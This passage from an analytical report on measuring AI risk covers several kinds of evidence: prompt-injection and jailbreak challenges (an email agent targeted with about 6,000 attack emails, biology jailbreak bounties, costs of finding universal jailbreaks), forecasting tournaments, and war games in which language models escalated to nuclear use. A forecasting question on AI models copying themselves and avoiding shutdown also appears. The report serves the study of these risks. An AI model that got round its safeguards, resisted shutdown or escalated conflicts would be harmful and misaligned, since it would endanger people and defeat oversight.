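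By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.05% per attempt, or one success in 2,000 emails. In Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest, attacks succeeded against the slightly older Opus 4.5 at ten times that rate, 0.5%. At the contest's rate, about 30 of these emails would have succeeded, so chance can't explain the difference.

The conditions can explain much of the difference in results between the two challenges. Gray Swan's entrants could see everything the agent did, including how it responded to each attack. People who emailed Irarrázaval's agent evidently knew the name of the secret file, since many put it in the subject line, but the agent had instructions not to reply without its owner's approval. Most of these attackers therefore had little chance to learn from a failed attempt.

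Participants also gave up quickly, after an average of three attempts each. Successful teams in LLMail-Inject, who couldn't see the assistant's response either, averaged far more attempts before they beat even one defence. Irarrázaval (2026) writes in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that most attacks were one-shot attempts. He thinks someone who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once.

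The emails weren't independent trials either. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip messages that looked similar to earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An ordinary assistant that receives one malicious email among a hundred genuine ones wouldn't have that warning. Skipped emails also shouldn't count as full attempts, so if the agent had properly read only half of the 6,000, the upper limit would double to 0.1%.

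Willison takes the result as a sign that developers have made such attacks much harder through model training, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Both conclusions are fair. The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers fail against this model with these instructions, but very little evidence about patient attackers, because few people who took part were patient.

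### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered rewards since 2025 for universal jailbreaks that get its models to answer dangerous questions about biology.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five, biology | $25,000 |
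| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 |

Later bounties followed the format of OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Applicants described their experience, OpenAI chose whom to admit, and those admitted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and all findings. A team that needed several jailbreaks to get the model to answer all ten questions could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards but required that attacks not trigger the company's moderation.

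OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions, which can make success much more likely. If a jailbreak has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it will work on all of them 11% of the time when there are ten questions and 33% of the time when there are five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward.

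OpenAI appears to have published no results from any of these programmes. Its announcements don't say how many people took part, how many hours they worked or whether anyone won. The GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with that model, says the purpose of the bounty is to learn of any universal jailbreak and fix it quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again.

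Outsiders can't infer much from the higher reward. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had won, because somebody had and the company wanted more reports, or because a more capable model made a jailbreak more dangerous.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Keeping the attacks secret makes sense for good safety reasons. A working jailbreak could help real attackers until the developer fixes it, and perhaps afterwards if the same idea works on other models. The answers it produces may also be dangerous. A non-disclosure agreement also lets a company invite specialists to work on questions it wouldn't want to publish.

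This argument is much weaker for totals. Outsiders could apply the rule of three if they knew how many people took part, how long they worked and how many succeeded, and a company could publish those numbers without revealing a method. Publishing a success might encourage attackers to keep looking, but the company could wait until it had fixed the weakness.

Secrecy also lets companies choose which results to release. If a company announces the programmes that nobody beat and says nothing about the others, its published record will look better than its safeguards are. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing that its safeguard was beaten in the public week. Promising to report the totals before a programme starts would do more to prevent selective reporting.

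*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, criticises current programmes for their secrecy and narrow scope, and notes that Anthropic's later bounty, worth up to $35,000, requires a non-disclosure agreement. According to the post, OpenAI's separate public safety bounty had rewarded six reports, with a recent average payment of $250. That bounty excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It is hard to tell from this partial record why so few reports were rewarded. The post considers robust systems the most likely explanation, but allows that too few people may have tried or that OpenAI may have judged reports too strictly.

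### Putting a price on a break

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes tests of four leading models in July 2026. The researchers automatically combined known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. This standard is easier to meet than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which required an answer to every question.

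| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. Each of the first two costs in the table is the amount the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found.

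The cost of breaking a model's safeguard can be more informative than whether it was broken, because cost distinguishes between models that all failed. Grok and Gemini were both broken, but Gemini cost nearly five times as much to break. The cost can also be compared with what attackers can afford. Almost anyone can afford $58, while $14,000 would deter many amateurs but no government. In the risk model from the first section, a low price should raise both the number of people who try and their chance of success.

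The cost estimate for the two unbroken models uses the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, at most 0.3% of such random attacks are likely to work, so an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong, because the figure is an average and some attackers would succeed for less. If 0.3% of attacks worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries.

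Readers also can't use the $14,200 figure to rank the unbroken models. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random attacks found nothing either. The figure depends on how much testing they did, and a larger test that also found nothing would have produced a higher one.

The dollar figures for the broken models also vary with the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber field at $24. A second method in the full report, which accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, gives $206. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers changed their assumptions, so it is more reliable than the dollar figures.

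These prices cover the use of the models but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the risk of getting caught. Skill can make a jailbreak much cheaper. Against Grok, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Once somebody has shared a jailbreak, the next attacker may pay nothing to find it.

An organization can also keep only part of its findings secret. FAR.AI published its counts and costs, removed details that could help attackers, and offered the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

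The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which limits what we can conclude from the zeros. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its release, so the two results don't conflict. But a specialist who charged $500 an hour and needed ten hours would cost $5,000, well below FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000 for an attacker working through its random combinations.

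## Prediction tournaments on AI progress and catastrophe

No exercise can reproduce a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so estimates of its probability have to come from forecasters. The largest effort so far to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters, helps lead the institute.

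The tournament had 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she also reports in the same write-up that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the 80 and the 89 are probably swapped.

### What the two groups predicted

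Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to give reasons for their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

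The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. The experts in the table are the roughly 30 who specialised in AI.

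| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and eight times for extinction from AI. Superforecasters also thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

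The two groups gave almost identical figures, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, which is evidence against the simple explanation that experts exaggerate small probabilities. Natural causes have a long record to work from, and the groups' estimates diverged for risks without one. General outlook also mattered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields, a problem discussed in a later section.

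Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks.

### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped the groups would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and prizes for good arguments.

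Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the medians fell only from twelve times to eight times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he puts little weight on these changes, because the statistical test treats the forecasts as independent and because news during those months may have reassured the experts. Dropout could also have lowered the experts' median without anyone changing their mind, if the more worried experts were more likely to leave. One reader of the institute's announcement, citing the full report, gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

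Rational people who saw the same evidence and arguments should have moved closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues find the failure to do so less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no test of their accuracy will embarrass them soon. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other people were.

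The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement describe teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive format with fewer people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Karger says participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments, but that the two groups still barely converged.

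The organisers also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best one was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if that happened. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to change their estimate very little on average.

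The groups were surprisingly close over a longer period. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The thousand-year forecasts are better read as statements of attitude, since nobody will ever score them. They still suggest that much of the groups' disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous, and that a question ending in 2100 makes the sceptics look less worried than they were.

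### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did roughly as badly as the bottom 3% of participants.

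Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

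| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four outcomes, by a factor of two to four. The outcomes are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they were, multiplying the factors would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by nearer to 3 to 1.

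The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the climate questions, which is a reason for caution about preferring the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, but it came only in AI. A habit of expecting fast progress would explain that pattern as well as superior knowledge of AI would.

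The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it did not.

Accuracy may still be relevant to judging long-term risk, despite this result. Karger had said in 2024 that he expected a muddled picture, because participants who disagreed sharply about catastrophe had made similar forecasts for the next few years. Similar forecasts receive similar accuracy scores, whatever happens. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which would weaken any real correlation. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave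 this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule should give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe, and some obvious rules fail to do this. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, and the score is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with lower scores better. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.42, but exaggerating to 100% improves it to 0.30.

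The Brier score squares the distance, which removes this incentive. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The second term is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. In the example, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 50% or 90% gives 0.25. Forecasters don't know the true probability, but the same algebra applies to the probability they believe, so their best strategy is to report that probability.

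A raw Brier score also depends on which questions a person answered, because of the first term. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties will score well without any skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a difficulty adjustment that penalises errors less on hard questions and gives less credit for success on easy ones.

### Seven hundred questions to tell 3% from 0.38%

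For rare events, the penalty for giving the wrong probability is tiny. Suppose two forecasters answer a series of questions on which the true chance is always 3%. One says 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100, and the other says 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. When an event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.0009 and the second 0.00001, so the second does slightly better. When an event does happen, they score 0.941 and 0.992, so the second does worse by 0.05.

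On average, the accurate forecaster's advantage per question is the second term of the formula:

(0.03 − 0.0038)² = 0.000686

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the difference between professional forecasters and a base-rate guess at about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. That difference is about 190 times as large.

The advantage also varies a great deal from question to question, because almost all of it comes from the few events that happen. Its standard deviation on a single question is

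2 × (0.03 − 0.0038) × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.00894

The standard error of an average over *n* independent questions is this figure divided by √*n*. For the average advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance,

*n* = (2 × 0.00894 / 0.000686)² ≈ 680

It therefore takes roughly 700 questions for the first forecaster's advantage to average two standard errors. About 20 of the events should happen, whereas the second forecaster expected two or three. Even 700 questions would often be too few, because the observed advantage would be smaller than two standard errors in about half of such tests.

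A small set of questions can easily favour the less accurate forecaster. If all 38 resolved questions had concerned events with a 3% chance, there would have been a 31% chance that none happened, in which case the forecaster who said 0.38% would have scored better on every question.

A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would reduce the number of questions needed to about 390. Overestimates are easier to detect. By the rule of three from the previous section, about 100 questions without an event would be enough to reject a forecast of 3%. But no scoring rule helps with forecasts of extinction itself, because there is only one future to observe and nobody would be left to be paid for a correct forecast. Forecasters could show skill on hundreds of other rare events, such as unusual accidents or bankruptcies, but readers would then have to assume that the skill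 carries over to AI.

It is also doubtful whether people can express such small probabilities. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it asked them again alongside a list of known low probabilities, such as that of death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the organisers removed the smallest examples from the list, several people moved to the new lowest one, so some were evidently just choosing the smallest number on offer.

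An institute staff member, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought superforecasters and experts would be less susceptible to the effect. That is likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate 600-fold. The institute had not tried the experiment on either group when Karger described it in 2024, so the tournament's extinction figures deserve less trust as absolute levels than as a ranking of the risks.

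### Rewards for questions nobody can settle in time

A prize that depends on the state of the world in 2100 gives forecasters little incentive today. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term indicators of long-term outcomes are hard to find.

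For every question that ran beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored better the closer their predictions came to the others' actual forecasts, and the organisers could calculate the scores as soon as the tournament ended. The idea is that if participants expect each other to seek the truth, the best way to predict the others' answers is to research the question carefully. Hadshar cites evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also make more accurate short-range forecasts, though nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

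Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other people think, which isn't always the same as what will happen. For example, a biologist who has found a danger nobody else knows about might believe the risk is 20% and be sure that everyone else will say 2%. She earns the most money by predicting that others will say 2%. She can still give 20% as her own forecast, but the reciprocal score doesn't reward her for being right. The persuasion prizes were meant to fill this gap by giving people with unusual knowledge a reason to share it. But the prizes depended on teammates' votes, and teammates may prefer arguments they already agree with.

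This objection matters because the forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, although that fifth was only five people. If reciprocal scores identify better forecasters, the true risk is probably lower than either group's overall median.

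Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may have scored well because they know how their colleagues think. They beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and anyone who did so and held a low estimate would have found it easy to predict a group whose median was low. The lower estimates of the top scorers are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

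### Biological risk with and without AI

The main tournament left out a question about engineered pathogens because the institute's funders feared that discussing it could spread dangerous information. Most participants were asked about it afterwards in a separate survey. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.8%, and the chance of extinction at 0.01%.

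These figures do not measure how much AI adds to the risk. They may also overlap with the AI estimates. Teams that explained how AI could cause a catastrophe mentioned biological weapons as one way, so a pandemic that criminals started with a chatbot's help could count under either heading.

The institute has since convened panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress and the biological risks of language models. It also planned to survey a panel of experts about AI repeatedly. Unlike a series of one-off surveys, asking the same people each time ensures that changes in the answers reflect changes in their views rather than in who was asked.

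For biological risk, the most useful forecasts are conditional. A panel can estimate the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic if language models reach a certain level of laboratory skill, and the chance if they don't. The difference is the panel's forecast of uplift, the risk that AI adds. If a panel gave 0.1% without the skill and 0.3% with it, the forecast uplift would be 0.2 percentage points a year.

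These forecasts are even harder to score than the tournament's. One applies if models reach the level of skill and the other if they don't, so only one can ever be tested. Testing it would take centuries of data, because the predicted risk is only a few tenths of a percent a year. The estimates are a disciplined summary of expert opinion, and the reasons behind them, such as which step of a project the experts think AI makes easier, are easier to check than the estimates themselves.

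### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete in these tournaments. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares forecasting bots with a team of ten professionals. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared 99 couldn't help a bot get selected.

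The professionals won by 1.25 points per question on the platform's scale, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead then fell to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie. The 95% interval ran from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots, so 99 questions were too few to show that the two were equal, though they did show that the professionals' lead from the year before had mostly gone. The professionals still do better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Making a team of bots larger doesn't by itself help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points.

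In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on one leaderboard. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on 20 August and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. AI systems finished first and second when the cup ended in September. According to the news agency AFP, no AI had won it before.

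The evidence from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, is more disputed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

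The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with fixed human results from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

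Another objection is that forecasters can see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore score respectably on these questions by copying the market, so parity on them is weak evidence of independent judgement. The Metaculus comparison avoids part of this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts.

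AI forecasters have the same weakness as superforecasters when estimating the risk of catastrophe, because their record comes from questions that resolve within months. They could still help with the work of testing. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast. At that pace, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to answer 700 rare-event questions, whereas an AI system could answer them all and give its reasons. Finding 700 independent questions and waiting for them to resolve would still take just as long.

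### Earlier dates for advanced AI

In 2022 the tournament's experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. Many forecasters now give much earlier dates. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

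These dates don't refer to the same thing as the tournament's, and they come from small groups that study AI closely, without a tournament's scoring or a comparison group. But they are consistent with the accuracy check, which found that both groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

The tournament's closing survey gives some idea of how earlier AGI dates would change the risk estimates. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI, meaning cheap AI able to do any human work or to transform the economy as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts who replied gave 6%, compared with 2%. Part of each rise may come from the wording, since the conditional question didn't specify AI as the cause. Someone who shared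 the superforecasters' views in 2022 and has since become sure that AGI is near should now give an estimate several times higher, but still a sixth of the experts' 6%.

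## War games and simulated influence campaigns

In a war game, players act out the decisions that might lead to a catastrophe, which gives the organisers a record of those decisions but no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. A forecaster can estimate that probability without explaining how the catastrophe would come about.

### Roles, turns and a debrief

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a small war game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played their own countries, and an older version of ChatGPT played Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours, and both sides had incomplete information. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent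 armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN and stopped exports of Arctic oil. Afterwards, the attachés and outside experts on Russia judged how believable the AI's behaviour had been.

In larger games, the control team uses the breaks between rounds to prepare the next round. After the last round, players explain their choices in a debrief. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls the debrief essential because much of a game's value lies in how and why players made their decisions. A tabletop exercise is a simpler form in which participants talk through their response to a scenario, often without a live opponent.

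A war game produces a set of decisions that informed people found plausible in one imagined situation. To measure how often a decision would occur in real crises, organisers would need many independent cases, and nobody can draw a random sample of future crises. For example, Wolfe's AI never made a nuclear threat. Even if every real crisis were a rerun of that game, one run without a threat would be statistically compatible with threats in up to 95% of runs.

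The experts on Russia thought the AI was too measured to be realistic. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation, and partly to the fact that language models tend to give reasonable, consensus-style answers. Other researchers have found that models escalate far more readily.

### The same crisis for experts and models

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same war game to people and language models. The human players were 214 national security experts, split into 48 teams that advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon had misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models, all long outdated, simulated whole teams of players in 80 games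 for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Lamparth and colleagues see this as considerable agreement. But finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two groups behave alike, especially here, because the 48 human teams were split across eight versions of the game, with about six teams per version.

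The players' described characters also had almost no effect on the models' output. Teams of pacifists and teams of "aggressive sociopaths" did not make significantly different choices, and the researchers describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. A model could therefore match experts' average choices and still leave out the disagreements that organisers hold war games to study.

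### Models as heads of state

Games without human players are easy to repeat. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) established a design that others have since adapted. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs per simulation. All five escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use.

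In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model that had little safety training. They then added an instruction of fewer than 50 words that told the model to write private notes on de-escalation before it acted. Over ten runs, the average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per nation per game, or about six actions across ten games, to none.

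Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one small model in one scenario, which is too little to support such a broad conclusion, and the score they used doesn't show whether the nations achieved their aims. The experiment gives better evidence that the measured rate of escalation depends on the prompt as well as the model.

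In the study that drew the most attention, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

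The 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, and each game gave the players many chances to launch one. The 21 games had 329 turns in total, so the two leaders made about 31 choices per game between them. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted online, notes that even the most aggressive model went as far as tactical nuclear use in at most 11% of its actions.

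Some of the games in the 95% may not have included a strike, because Payne's category covers every action ranked at or above tactical use, including a threat of strategic attack. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations, but GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in only 64% of its games.

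The critique's main target is a rule that simulated accidents. When a leader chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a harsher one, never a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both times by escalating an action GPT-5.2 had chosen. Payne discloses this but elsewhere cites the same two wars as proof that GPT-5.2 was willing to wage all-out nuclear war. The critique is right that an accident can't show willingness, but the actions GPT-5.2 did choose were still extreme. It chose an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other.

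Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a time limit. Its median peak score rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where all-out war scores 1,000. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model was cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

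### One answer or a whole game

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions to test how stable such choices are. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crisis escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models.

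In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in under 2%. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of crisis prompts. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and different advice may be appropriate.

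GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its single answers, but it used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 64% of its games in Payne's study. Part of the gap comes from repetition, since a player with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each of 16 turns would use nuclear weapons in about 28% of games. Much of the rest probably comes from the conditions of Payne's game, where models faced an opponent that was also escalating, sometimes had a deadline, and could win.

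### Which findings have held up

Later studies have reproduced the direction of several effects but not the rates. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested four models in a conflict game and found that adding rival powers made war more common in all four. The increase ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5 to 30 for Claude Sonnet, and the models' rates of war already differed widely before the rivals were added.

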